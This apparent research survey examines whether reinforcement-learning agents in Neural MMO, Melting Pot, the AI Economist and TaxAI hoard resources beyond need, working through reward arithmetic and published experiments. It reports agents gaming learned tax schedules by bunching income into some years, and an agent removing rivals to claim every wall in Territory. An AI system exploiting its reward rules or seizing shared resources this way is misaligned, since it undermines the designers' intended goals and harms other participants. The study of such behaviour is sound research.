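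One Neural MMO example rewards killing other players. Each kill adds 0.06 to progress, with an extra 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the third. Progress reaches its maximum of 1 at ten kills, so further kills add nothing. A user could write the same kind of function for gold and so set the value of each coin directly.

The wiki's sample tasks include *Hoard*, which asks a team to accumulate 20 gold. If progress is the fraction collected, each of the first 20 coins has a terminal value of 0.05 and the 21st has none. A team that gathers 20 coins is just completing its assigned task. Another predicate, *FullyArmed*, requires a complete set of armour, a weapon and ammunition. It counts only what agents have equipped, so spare hats in the bag don't help. But skill levels become valuable, because agents need them to wear the better armour.

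*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,297 training tasks and 63 evaluation tasks, from eating and drinking to making money on the market. Each agent got one task at the start of an episode. A language model converted the task's code into a list of numbers, which the agent received as part of its input, so the input showed from the first tick whether the agent needed gold. Because the task stayed the same for the whole episode, an agent that gathered a surplus could not have been preparing for a different task.

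Entrants could add their own rewards in training. One of the two winning entries rewarded any increase in an agent's gold and penalized any decrease, to discourage useless purchases. This makes gold valuable in itself during training, much like coin in the AI Economist, even when the agent's task doesn't involve money.

Version 3 of Neural MMO is a rewrite for speed. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes it as a world of hundreds to thousands of agents with foraging, combat, levelling, items, equipment and trade, and reports a training run of 640 billion steps. The game systems resemble those of Neural MMO 2.0, but a coin's value depends on the reward used in each training run.

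### Which goods could show option value

With the default survival reward, the four questions have these answers:

| | Can the agent store it? | Does the reward count the holding? | Does it have several uses? | Does the agent learn the use too late to acquire more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | Only up to 100 | No | Staying alive and healing | No |
| Rations and potions | Yes, one per slot | No | Own use or sale | Sometimes |
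| Armour, weapons and tools | Yes, one per slot | No | Own use or sale | Rarely |
| Ammunition | Yes, without limit | No | Own use or sale | Sometimes |
| Gold | Yes, without limit | No | Anything on the market | Sometimes |
| Skill levels | Yes, up to level 10 | No | Fighting and unlocking items | No |

A predicate can change the second column to yes for any good, and the third then matters much less.

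"Sometimes" in the last column refers to emergencies. An agent doesn't know whether it will run short of health or food next, and it has no time to earn more gold in the middle of a fight. Gold can help with either shortage and takes up no inventory slot, so under a survival objective it is the good most likely to have option value.

A large stock of gold would be weak evidence that agents value it, because they kill NPCs for armour and experience and pick up the gold as a by-product. It would be stronger evidence if agents chose to attack a poorly armoured NPC with a lot of gold over a well-armoured one with little.

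## Melting Pot's rules: which worlds let agents hold anything

Neural MMO and the AI Economist each have one economy, but every Melting Pot world has its own rules, and in several of them an agent cannot hold anything. In those worlds, an agent gets its reward on touching an apple, coin or piece of ore, and the item never enters an inventory, although it looks like the goods on the other two platforms.

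### Training on the world, testing with strangers

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate consists of the map, the objects and the rules by which they change. The background population is a set of players, called bots, that the designers trained in advance. A scenario puts the agents under test (the focal population) into the substrate with some of these bots.

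Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never on the scenario. The agents therefore know how apples grow but have not met the other players. Learning stops before the test begins, but the agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained can still respond to what they see because they have an LSTM, a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

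Commons Harvest, a world of apple patches for seven players, has some scenarios with five focal agents and two bots, and others with two focal agents and five bots. Agapiou and colleagues call a scenario resident mode when most players are focal agents and visitor mode when most are bots. Players can zap each other, which takes the victim out of the game for a while. Some bots never zap, because the designers penalized zapping while training them. Others zap readily, because they trained alongside players that got a bonus for it. A researcher could put the same agents next to peaceful bots and then next to aggressive ones, and compare how much they gather.

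The score is the average reward of the focal agents. It leaves out whatever they still hold at the end and any reward the bots lose because of them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest two extra measures, the bots' average reward and how unequally the bots share it. Neither would reveal an agent that carries far more than it needs, unless the surplus lowers somebody's reward.

### Apples that pay at once

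In Commons Harvest, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and cannot store apples. A new apple can grow in the empty spot, with a probability per step that depends on how many apples are left within two cells: 2.5% with three or more, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and zero with none. If players strip an isolated patch bare, it never recovers. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues adapted this regrowth rule for reinforcement learning in 2017 to study shared resources such as fisheries and pastures.

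The only way to save in this world is to leave apples uneaten. In an isolated, plus-shaped patch of five apples, all five spots lie within two cells of one another, so every empty spot has all the remaining apples as neighbours. A lone agent could eat down to a certain number of apples, then eat each new one as soon as it appears.

| Apples left standing | Eaten at the start | New apples per step | New apples in 1,000 steps | Total reward with γ = 0.99 |
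|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 × 0.025 = 0.025 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The last column uses the discount factor of Agapiou and colleagues' agents and lets the harvest go on indefinitely, and here the best plan is to leave three apples. The agent gives up a reward of 3 now for a stream of new apples worth 4.95, so the three apples are an investment with a return of about 65%.

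That return goes to whoever picks the new apples. If the agent is standing next to the last three and one neighbour will take half of everything that grows, the agent's half is worth about 2.5. It therefore does better to eat the three now, even though the neighbour never over-harvests. Discounting is much of the reason. An agent that counted all rewards equally would expect 25 apples from its half over 1,000 steps and would leave the three alone.

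A neighbour that strips the patch is worse. Let q be the chance per step that somebody comes along and eats everything. Waiting is then worth

0.05 × (g + g² + g³ + …) = 0.05 × g/(1 − g), where g = 0.99 × (1 − q)

This exceeds 3 only if q is below about 0.65%, or less than one raid every 155 steps on average. On an open field with six other players, an agent can reasonably expect a raid sooner than that.

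Agapiou and colleagues point out that a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple of a patch, except near the end of an episode. With γ at 0.99, this small patch is an exception. When one apple is left, a second takes about 250 steps to regrow and a third takes another 67, after which the patch is productive again. Waiting is worth about 0.84, less than the 1 for eating the apple now.

Whether the lone agent should spare the last apple also depends on the version of the rules. *Commons Harvest*, the documentation of an independent port of this world to the Python library PettingZoo, gives a 0.25% chance of regrowth for a spot with one neighbour on the open map. At that rate, waiting is worth about 1.5, so the agent should spare the apple.

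In the Closed version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, while the Partnership version has a room that takes two players to defend. A player that keeps others out lowers q and can harvest its patch as if it were alone. As with houses in the AI Economist and foliage in Neural MMO, players benefit from controlling the place where the resource grows. Agapiou and colleagues treat shutting others out as the best available solution. They add that taking turns could bring the group as much with less inequality, though they have never seen agents learn to do it.

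Other worlds also reward players on pickup. In Coins, a player gets 1 for picking up any coin, and if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players don't keep the coins, so taking all of them is more like picking apples than hoarding. In Externality Mushrooms, players can't save food for long by leaving it on the ground, because uneaten mushrooms spoil after 75 to 200 steps.

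### Clean rivers and planted berries

Clean Up also gives a reward of 1 per apple, but the players have to keep the apples growing themselves. Seven players share an orchard and a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the apples' growth and, past a certain level, stops it. A player can remove a little pollution at a time, but only by leaving the orchard and standing near the dirt. The cleaner gets no reward for the time spent, and any of the seven can eat the apples that grow as a result.

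According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, so five can eat at any moment without slowing growth. Some bots clean only if they see at least two or three other players cleaning. That gives an agent a second reason to clean, since doing so can prompt a bot to clean too.

In Allelopathic Harvest the shared investment is planting. The map has 348 berry plants in three colours, 116 of each at the start, and players can change the colour of unripe berries. An unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 per step for every berry of its colour on the map. With equal numbers of each colour, a berry takes about 1,700 steps on average to ripen, which is most of a 2,000-step episode. If all the plants are the same colour, it takes about 575. Eight players get a reward of 2 for red berries and 1 for the others, while the other eight get 2 for green and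 1 for the others, so the two groups benefit most from different colours taking over. Replanting a berry brings everyone slightly closer to a faster harvest, but it takes time the player could have spent eating.

Factory of the Commons has a capital good, meaning one that produces other goods. Three players feed blue cubes into machines to get apples. One kind of machine turns a cube into an apple and a fresh cube, and another turns it into two apples. The cubes never regenerate. In a scenario where the other two players are bots that use only the first kind, Agapiou and colleagues recommend putting all but one of the remaining cubes through the second kind, then reusing the last cube in the first kind. That cube provides apples for the rest of the episode, while each additional cube is worth two apples, so an agent that saved them all would keep more capital than it could use well.

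### Tokens that set a later payoff

A family of worlds with "in the Matrix" in their names does give players a bag. Each world is a spatial version of a classic two-player game, such as rock-paper-scissors or the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Each player starts with one token for every available choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means one "cooperate" token and one "defect" token.
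2. Players walk around and pick up more tokens, which earn nothing at pickup. They can see their own bag but not anybody else's.
3. A player hits another with an interaction beam, and the two play the game. Each one's strategy is the mixture in its bag, so three defect tokens and one cooperate token count as 75% defection.
4. Both get their payoff, both bags go back to one token of each kind, and both players leave the game for 50 steps, or for 5 in the version with repeated encounters.

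With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues list for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's reward works out at 3c + d, where c is the opponent's share of cooperate tokens and d is the player's own share of defect tokens. A player that has picked up k defect tokens and nothing else has d = (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the marginal value of holding is

M(k) = 1/((k + 2)(k + 3))

The first extra token adds 0.17 to the payoff, the second 0.08 and the tenth less than 0.01. No rule limits the number of tokens, but together the extra tokens can never add more than 0.5, because full defection is the maximum.

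Only the proportions of the tokens a player holds determine its strategy, so ten of each kind give the same strategy as one of each. Extra tokens can even be a disadvantage, because they make the strategy harder to change. A player with one of each moves from 50% to 67% defection by picking up one defection token, while a player with ten of each moves only to 52%. This matters in rock-paper-scissors, where it helps to find out what an opponent is collecting and then gather the counter to it.

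No player can steal tokens, although anyone within range can force an encounter and so empty both bags.

In the first Melting Pot, bags started empty by default, so a single defect token meant 100% defection and a second added nothing. The winner of an encounter usually stayed in play with its tokens, while the loser was removed for 200 steps. An agent could therefore earn rewards from the same stock several times in one episode, which the later rules prevent. Anyone comparing hoarding across studies of these worlds needs to know which version the agents played.

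In Gift Refinements, tokens appear on the ground, and a player can hold up to 15 of each of three types. It can eat its whole stock in one action, and each token gives a reward of 1, whatever its type. When a player fires a gift beam at another, the giver loses one token of the rawest type it has, and the receiver gets three of the next type. Players can also give tokens of the third type, but these don't multiply.

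Agapiou and colleagues describe an exchange in which one player picks up a raw token and gives it to another, who receives three tokens of the second type. The second player gives one back, and it becomes three tokens of the third type. The first player now has three tokens and the second has two. If the players pass on everything they can, one raw token becomes nine. Under the rules in *Gift Refinements*, a documentation page of the same PettingZoo port, each token given becomes five, so the maximum is 25.

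For a player without a partner, a token is worth 1 whenever the player eats it, and waiting only discounts that reward. The player's one reason to build up a stock is to save actions, since eating fifteen tokens together takes one action and eating each after pickup takes fifteen. A player with a partner can also give raw tokens away, which is worth more than eating them if the partner gives something back. Both uses are instrumental, and players can't take each other's tokens. A bag full of raw tokens late in an episode would be a fairly clear sign of waste, since the agent could have eaten them or given them away.

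### Walls that pay rent

In Territory, agents hold walls on the map. They claim a wall by painting it in their own colour, either by touching it or by flinging paint up to two cells. The paint takes 25 steps to dry. After that, the wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step until someone repaints or destroys it.

With 1,000 steps left, a safe wall is worth about 9.75. An agent with γ at 0.99 values it at

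0.01 × 0.99^25/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.78

which is less than one apple in Commons Harvest. In the first version of Melting Pot a claim took 100 steps to start paying, and the same calculation gives 0.37.

An agent's fortieth painted wall earns the same reward as its first. Painted walls are valuable in themselves, since the player never has to use them for anything. An agent's holdings are limited only by the number of walls on the map, the time needed to paint them and the difficulty of defending them. An agent that paints every wall it can reach is therefore doing what it is rewarded for, and none of its walls are surplus.

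Other players can take a wall by painting over it. The new paint takes another 25 steps to dry, so two players who keep repainting the same wall earn nothing from it. Players can also zap walls and each other. Two hits destroy a wall for good or remove a player for the rest of the episode. Removing a player makes all its walls unclaimed again, so rivals gain more from removing a player who owns more walls.

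Territory: Rooms starts each player in a separate room, which suggests a peaceful division. A player that breaks out to invade a neighbour destroys part of the wall it wanted to claim and leaves its own room undefended. Agapiou and colleagues expect similar trouble when one of nine players is a bot that does nothing, because whoever takes over the idle player's room may end up with more than it can guard and tempt the others to attack.

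One scenario in Territory: Open puts a single agent among eight idle bots. Agapiou and colleagues call it rational there for the agent to claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if it first zaps out its potential competitors. An agent that removes everyone and takes all the walls gets an excellent score, so a safety researcher would also have to check the bots' reward, or choose a different scenario, before taking a high score as evidence of good behaviour.

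Chemistry contains a smaller asset of this kind. Players carry molecules, one at a time, to set off reactions that produce food. Some versions contain distractor molecules that give a low, steady reward to whoever is holding one. A distractor therefore has terminal value, and an agent can keep holding one and miss the better reward from running the reactions, but it cannot accumulate them.

Paintball: King of the Hill comes closer to a test of taking too much land. Two teams paint the ground, and a team controls the hill in the middle once its colour covers at least 80% of the hill. Ground elsewhere earns no reward, but players have more health on their own colour, and nobody can walk across the other team's paint. A researcher could measure how much ground a team paints away from the hill and test whether that helps it win the hill. Painting more than 80% of the hill is sensible, since the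 opponents keep painting over it.

### Fruit to eat or trade

The fruit in Fruit Market: Concentric Rivers is Melting Pot's closest equivalent to the wood and stone in the AI Economist. The map has apple trees, banana trees and three rings of water, and crossing the water uses stamina. A player harvests fruit by standing on a tree for a random length of time. The fruit goes into the player's bag, which has no capacity limit, and gives no reward until the player eats it.

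Half the players are apple farmers, who harvest apples more easily but get more reward from eating bananas. The others are banana farmers, with the opposite skills and tastes. A player trades by making an offer like "one apple for two bananas". The exchange happens if a nearby player is offering two bananas for one apple and both have the fruit. An apple farmer can eat its apples for a small reward each, gather a few bananas slowly, or gather many apples and swap them for bananas.

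Suppose an apple farmer gets twice as much reward from a banana as from an apple, and apples trade one for one. With γ at 0.99, carrying an apple to market is better than eating it immediately if the trade comes within 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about one half. A farmer far from any banana farmer should therefore eat some of its crop. If the price rises to two bananas for an apple, carrying the apple is better if the trade comes within 138 steps.

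Players also have a hunger meter, and they lose a lot of stamina if it reaches zero. Any fruit refills it, so a few pieces in the bag serve the same purpose as rations in Neural MMO, but without taking up slots. Any fruit beyond what a player needs for the trip and can expect to trade is surplus.

Agapiou and colleagues also expect a third strategy if prices differ across the map. A player could buy fruit where it is cheap, carry it over the water and sell it where it is expensive, without producing anything. This trader would need a larger inventory than a farmer, so a researcher who looked only at inventory size could mistake it for a hoarder.

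### The worlds side by side

| What the resource does | World | Ceiling on holdings | Can others take it? | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on pickup | Commons Harvest | Nothing to hold | Yes, any fruit left to grow | Immediate reward value |
| Pays on pickup | Clean Up | Nothing to hold | Yes, apples that others' cleaning produced | Immediate reward value |
| Sets a later payoff | "In the Matrix" games | None | No, but an encounter empties both bags | Instrumental, and only through the mixture |
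| Sets a later payoff | Gift Refinements | 15 per type | No, only the owner can give it | Instrumental |
| Pays over time | Territory | Walls on the map | Yes, by painting over it or removing the owner | Terminal |
| Serves for eating or trade | Fruit Market | None | Only in a trade both players accept | Instrumental, with some option value |

Fruit Market is the only one of these worlds where option value could plausibly explain a surplus. An apple farmer can eat an apple or trade it for a banana, but doesn't know the price until it meets a buyer. By then the farmer may be far from the apple trees, with water in between. The option value is still modest, as it is for wood and stone in the AI Economist, because the farmer can go back for more. A researcher could strengthen the test by comparing farmers that face the same price in every episode with farmers whose price changes, and counting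 the apples each brings to its first trade.

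## Training experiments in taxed economies

In Gather-Trade-Build, an agent has a reason to collect coin until the next house is no longer worth the labour. The rules alone don't show whether trained agents stop near that point or end up with more wood and stone than they use. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Zheng and colleagues designed to compare taxes.

### How the agents learn

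All the agents in a run share one neural network, but the network receives each agent's own observations, such as its skill, inventory and surroundings, so one agent can build while another gathers. Zheng and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

Agents first train in an economy without taxes for 25 or 50 million steps (Zheng and colleagues give both figures), then for another billion steps with taxes. In the first phase, the penalty for labour starts low and rises gradually. Untrained agents move about at random and are penalised for every step, so under the full penalty they may learn to do nothing. In the second phase, the highest tax rate allowed rises from 10% to 100%.

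Early in training, gathering barely lowers agents' reward. They might learn to pick up everything and keep the habit, like the agents that collected useless keys. A billion more steps with the full penalty for gathering probably remove most of this habit, because each unneeded unit of wood then lowers the reward a little.

Zheng and colleagues compared four tax regimes: no taxes, the 2018 US federal schedule, the Saez tax and the AI Economist. The Saez tax uses a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, meaning how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. Under the AI Economist, a second network sets the rates and learns alongside the agents. Zheng and colleagues ran each Open-Quadrant experiment with ten random seeds and each Split-World experiment with five.

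This design is good for measuring how incentives change what agents accumulate. Two agents in the same run share a network, so if one holds more coin, the cause is its skill, its location or what happened to it in the episode. The design is weaker for finding out whether training sometimes produces hoarders, because that requires comparing runs with different seeds, and there are only five or ten.

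### Gatherers, builders and the largest pile of coin

Without taxes, agents with low build-skill learn to gather and sell wood and stone, while agents with high build-skill learn to buy these materials and build. Zheng and colleagues plot one episode in which labour, income and utility all rise with build-skill. The richest agent also works the most, as expected from its much higher stopping point.

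Starting positions may contribute to this division of labour. In the later experiments on the Open-Quadrant map, the least skilled agents start next to the wood and the most skilled start in the empty quadrant, where they have nothing to gather. But in the 2020 experiments, Zheng and colleagues assigned skills and starting positions at random, and agents still specialized.

In a sample episode from 2020, the two least skilled agents only gather and sell, and the most skilled does almost nothing but build. The remaining agent, which gets 16.5 coins per house, builds several houses early on and then switches to gathering and selling. The utility function can explain the switch. Suppose this agent has one wood and one stone, and each would sell for 4 coins. Building brings in 8.5 coins more than selling but adds about 2.2 more labour. An extra coin is worth about C^(−0.23) to an agent with C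 coins, so building is better while

8.5 × C^(−0.23) > 2.2

which holds up to about 350 coins. The same calculation for all four skill levels gives:

| Coins per house | Better to build than to sell until the agent has about |
|---|---|
| 11.3 | 6 coins |
| 13.3 | 45 coins |
| 16.5 | 350 coins |
| 22.2 | 3,300 coins |

The least skilled agent should hardly ever build, and the most skilled should build throughout. The agent in between changes jobs once it is rich enough that the extra coins no longer justify the labour.

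The price of 4 coins comes from *AI Economist Training Examples*, a reimplementation by the GitHub user akirasosa, who trained agents in the original software with simpler networks and published their trades. In the free market, the best builder bought 104 wood and 96 stone at about 4 coins each and built 108 houses. Based on its payments and an assumed starting balance of 10 coins per agent, which the totals imply, it finished with about 1,610 coins, or 60% of all the coin in the economy.

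That is a large fortune, but about as large as the reward function makes worthwhile. After paying for materials, the builder would net 14.3 coins from another house, which would add about 2.6 to its utility at that level of wealth. The labour would subtract 2.4 if it takes one step between houses and 2.6 if it takes two. The trades aren't evidence of a stockpile of materials. The 108 houses used 108 wood and 108 stone, so the builder must have gathered at least 16 units beyond what it bought, and it has a surplus only if it gathered more than that.

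In another run, akirasosa taxed all income at 100%. The agents built only seven houses, and total coin fell from 2,690 to 190. akirasosa notes that this run should have used two training phases and a gradual rise in taxes, so the agents may have failed to learn. But the utility function implies much the same outcome. When four agents share all revenue equally, the best builder keeps 5.6 coins from each house. Once each agent has about 47 coins, those 5.6 coins add about 2.3 to the builder's utility, and the labour of building and taking one step subtracts about the same amount.

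A third run suggests that diminishing utility was not the only limit on the builder. Here akirasosa rewarded every agent with the total coin in the economy, so labour no longer reduced their reward. The best builder put up 110 houses, only two more than in the free market, and total coin rose by only 16%. The supply of materials or imperfect training may also have held the builder back. Materials sold for 8 to 10 coins, close to the maximum price of 10. Payments between agents didn't change anyone's reward in this run, so buyers had no reason to resist a high price.

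### What the taxes did

Zheng and colleagues mostly judge a tax by multiplying equality by productivity. Productivity is the total coin in the economy. Equality is based on the Gini index and runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all agents own the same amount.

In 2020, the AI Economist scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on this measure. Compared with the free market, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In later experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that it beat the Saez tax by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. The margin may have shrunk partly because they used a stronger version of the Saez tax. In 2020 they estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula from the agents' past incomes. Later they tried a range of values and kept the best one, which was about 3 for the four-agent economy, compared with 0.87 from a standard regression.

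One reason for the mismatch is that a tax on one agent changes what other agents earn. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although they never earn enough to pay that rate. An agent's wood can therefore lose value because of a tax on someone else, which matters when comparing resource stocks across tax regimes.

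Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people, who played for real money. They divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the trained agents. In 51 episodes with 58 participants, the learned schedule scored about as high as the Saez tax, and higher than the free market, on equality times productivity. In a second set of episodes, it beat all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

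### Three hundred coins in one year

Trained agents with high incomes learned to earn a lot in some tax years and little in others, which can lower their total tax. For example, if a hypothetical schedule taxes income at 10% up to 39 coins, 50% from 39 to 160, and 10% above that, concentrating income in one year puts more of it in the low-rate bracket above 160 coins. The schedule that the AI Economist learned has a similar shape, with its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and low rates from 160 to 510.

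An agent that earns 150 coins in a year pays 10% of 39 and 50% of 111, which is 59.4. Doing this for two years costs 118.8. If it earns 300 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 3.9 on the first 39 coins, 60.5 on the next 121 and 14 on the last 140, for a total of 78.4. Under US rates, bunching income has the opposite effect:

| Income in the two years | Tax under the example schedule | Tax under the US schedule |
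|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 118.8 | 60.3 |
| 200 and 100 | 102.8 | 63.5 |
| 300 and 0 | 78.4 | 80.2 |

Four agents share the revenue equally, so the agent loses a quarter of the 40.4 coins it saves and is about 30 coins better off.

In general, when tax rates rise with income, an agent that earns a given total pays the least tax by earning the same amount every year. Income shifted from a bad year to a good one is taxed at the same or a higher rate. Concentrating income in some years lowers the total tax only if the rate drops at some income level.

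To measure whether agents time their income to reduce their tax, Zheng and colleagues compare the tax an agent paid with what it would have paid if it had earned the same total evenly over ten years. They found savings under the learned taxes and none under the US schedule. The fixed US rates rise with income, so uneven income could never have saved tax there. Under a schedule with low top rates, a high earner saves tax through any large swing in income, even one caused by a temporary shortage of wood. The savings alone therefore don't prove that agents time their income on purpose.

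Other results make deliberate timing more likely. In an example episode from 2020, the most skilled agent alternates between years of high and low income under the AI Economist, as the tax schedule encourages. In the later experiments, yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins, where the learned rates are low, were at least 64% more common than under the other regimes, and incomes above 510 were 92% rarer. An agent could also have reached the 204 to 510 bracket more often by earning more every year, so the best check would be to compare how much the same agent's income varies from year to year under the learned taxes and under the US schedule. The AI Economist lost revenue as tax gaming increased, but still collected more than the other planners.

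Zheng and colleagues describe income shifting as working hard in one year and doing little in the next. Stocking up on materials in the quiet year would make this easier. Suppose the best builder pays 4 coins per unit of material, so that each house nets 14.2 coins. It has to build 21 houses to earn about 300 coins in a year. Each house takes four steps (two market orders, a move and the building itself), so the builder is busy for 84 of the year's 100 steps, and other agents must have 42 units to sell at the right moments. If the builder already had all the materials, it would need only 42 steps.

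But buying materials in advance can raise a builder's total tax. If the builder has no other income in the quiet year, spending 168 coins on materials makes its income negative, and it gets no refund for the loss. In the busy year its income is then 466 coins instead of 298, which adds about 17 coins of tax under the example schedule. Gathering materials avoids this extra tax, so a builder that stocks up for tax reasons should prefer to gather.

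Zheng and colleagues plot the agents' coin, income, labour, trades and taxes, but none of their published figures shows how much wood or stone agents hold at the end of a tax year. Their released data include logs of 40 episodes for each experiment. The description of the release doesn't list what the logs record, but they may well include inventories. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) extends the same software and plots how much of each resource the agents hold during an episode. If the original logs also record inventories, a researcher could check for stockpiles without training new agents. The published results show that agents shift income and labour between years, but it is so far only an inference from the rules that they do this by stockpiling goods.

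The check would need care, because training rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their actions, which alone can leave a few units in their bags. If agents hold stock for tax reasons, their stocks should be larger just before a year ends than in the middle of it, and this difference should be greater under taxes with low top rates than under the US schedule.

### More materials and a vote on taxes

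Dizaji adds iron and soil to the original wood and stone. Six agents build red houses from wood and stone, and blue houses from iron and soil. Each material still goes into only one kind of house, so an agent with plenty of iron but no soil is in much the same position as one with stone but no wood on the Split-World map.

The variant also uses tax money in a new way, to plant or extract more of the four materials. In one version each agent directs its own taxes by ranking the materials, in another the planner counts the agents' votes, and in a third the planner decides alone. When agents have a say, a trader with a lot of iron would have a reason to rank iron last so that it stays scarce. Voting gives agents no reason to hold more coin, though, because their taxes depend on income, not savings.

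Dizaji was studying how agents come to share a language, and draws no conclusions about stockpiling from the plots of resources. Each setting had only one run, of 5,000 episodes, and agents rarely chose to build together, the behaviour that required a shared language. Dizaji calls the results tentative.

*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes*, an earlier variant by Dizaji, compared two maps under a ruler with arbitrary power. On the map with resources in isolated bands, every agent ended up powerless and the ruler's net tax revenue fell to zero. On the map with evenly spread resources, the agents split into social classes and the ruler kept collecting taxes. If results like these hold up over more runs, map layout could affect who accumulates resources as much as an agent's goals do. An experiment on acquisition would then have to use several maps before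 attributing a difference in wealth to the agents.

### Savings that earn a return

Unlike the AI Economist, most economic models keep saving and consumption apart. In a Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard model of households with uncertain earnings, households get utility from what they consume, and they save for the future. *TaxAI* (2023) turns this model into a simulator for reinforcement learning. A household's income in each period is

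i = W·e·h + r·a

where W is the wage rate, e the household's productivity, h its working hours, a its savings and r the return on them. Households pay taxes on income, savings and consumption, and cannot borrow. A household's productivity is usually normal, but with a small probability it jumps to a "superstar" level, and later it may drop back.

Savings in this model therefore have instrumental value, and some of it is option value, because a household saves before it knows what it will earn. Suppose a household lives for two periods, gets utility ln(c) from consuming c, and earns no interest. It has 100 coins now and will earn either 100 or 20 in the next period, with equal probability. The best amount s to save satisfies

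1/(100 − s) = ½ · 1/(100 + s) + ½ · 1/(20 + s)

which gives s ≈ 29. The left side is the value of one more coin spent now, and the right side is the expected value of one more coin later. If the household knew its future income in advance, it would save 40 before a bad period and nothing before a good one, or 20 on average. The extra 9 coins are insurance against not knowing. In the good case, the household has saved 29 coins that it turned out not to need, though it can still enjoy spending them.

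This is close to the shopping-list example, where an agent gathers more coins if it learns only later what it has to buy. The household's motive is easier to confuse with others, because if savings earn a return, a household may save to grow its money even when it knows its future income exactly. To isolate the insurance motive, a researcher would have to vary the uncertainty while keeping the return fixed.

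*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance*, a 2025 study, extends TaxAI with a universal basic income, a regular payment to every household. In the two-period example, a basic income of 20 coins per period, leaving aside the taxes that pay for it, would lower savings from about 29 to 27.5 coins. A household that knows its future income would still save 20 coins on average. The guaranteed payment thus reduces the savings that come from uncertainty but does not eliminate them.

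In such simulators, the method determines whether saving is learned or built in. The rules of *TaxAI* set the wage, the return on savings and a ban on borrowing, but the households choose how much to save. Under the learning methods, they make this choice by trial and error, so they could in principle learn to save too much. *TaxAI* compares seven learning methods with two traditional economic ones, which provide a standard for judging the learned behaviour.

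Economists also use neural networks to solve this kind of model directly. They write down a condition like the equation above, which every optimal saver must satisfy, and train the network until its choices meet the condition as closely as possible. The condition already determines how much saving is enough. If the network saved too much, its developers would treat this as an error and keep training, so a finished model provides little evidence about whether learning agents tend to over-accumulate.

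TaxAI has the useful savings that Gather-Trade-Build lacks, but it leaves out most of the rivalry. A household can't fence off a forest or corner the market in stone, and it sees other households only as two groups, the richest 10% and the poorest 50%. A household that saved far more than it needed would be over-accumulating, but it couldn't directly use its savings to shut others out.

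## Neural MMO populations and competitions

Agents in Neural MMO can crowd each other away from food and kill each other for it, unlike the households in TaxAI. The developers' first experiments varied the number of competing agents. Hundreds of entrants later built agents for public competitions, and their reports are the best evidence of what Neural MMO agents do with spare goods and gold.

### Crowded maps

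In 2019 Suarez and colleagues used a simpler game than version 2.0, with no items or gold. An agent started with 32 units each of food and water and used one of each per tick. Stepping on a forest tile gave it 5 food and emptied the tile, which took 40 ticks on average to regrow. Each tile thus produced about one unit of food every eight ticks, so an agent needed about eight tiles to stay alive. A population of 128 needed about 1,024 tiles, or 16% of an 80 by 80 map. A lone agent could survive with almost no skill, but agents in a large population had to search for food.

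Agents could also get food and water by attacking each other, since each point of damage moved one unit of each from the victim to the attacker. A close-range hit did 10 damage, enough to kill an agent in full health, and could bring in as much food as two forest tiles.

Suarez and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight populations together, where a population is a group of up to 16 agents that share a neural network. The maps therefore held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents. Average lifetimes from these runs are not comparable, because survival is harder among competent rivals. To compare the runs, the developers put agents from different runs into one world, copying online game companies that sometimes merge the players of several servers. Agents from runs with more agents consistently did better, even though each of their networks had learned from a smaller share of every batch of experience.

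Two more experiments, on a single fixed map, varied the number of agents and the number of populations separately. With more agents, more of the map was explored. When there were more populations, they spread into separate regions. A single population tended to follow one deep path into the map, while eight made many shallower ones. Suarez and colleagues reason that agents cannot out-compete copies of themselves, so each population looks for an area with enough food for all its members. On randomly generated maps, the link between crowding and exploration was much weaker. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) again reported exploration and specialization from simple models.

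The separate regions look a little like territories, but the developers' maps show only where agents walked. They don't show whether agents kept others out or whether a region held more food than its population needed.

In 2021, Suarez and colleagues ran a similar test with food, water and skills but no fighting. They trained for one day with at most 4, 32 or 256 agents on the map.

| Most agents on the map in training | Average lifetime (ticks) | Average distance from starting point (tiles) | Average foraging skill level |
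|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 | 21.6 |

Agents from the smallest run had learned to feed only near their starting point, so they crowded together and starved when the map held more agents at test time.

The last column comes closest to measuring a stock of resources, because in that version gathering raised an agent's foraging level, which raised the amount it could carry. But agents from the largest run lived 2.5 times as long and ate more meals, so their level would be higher even if they never ate more than they needed. None of the published measures covers how much food or water the agents had in reserve.

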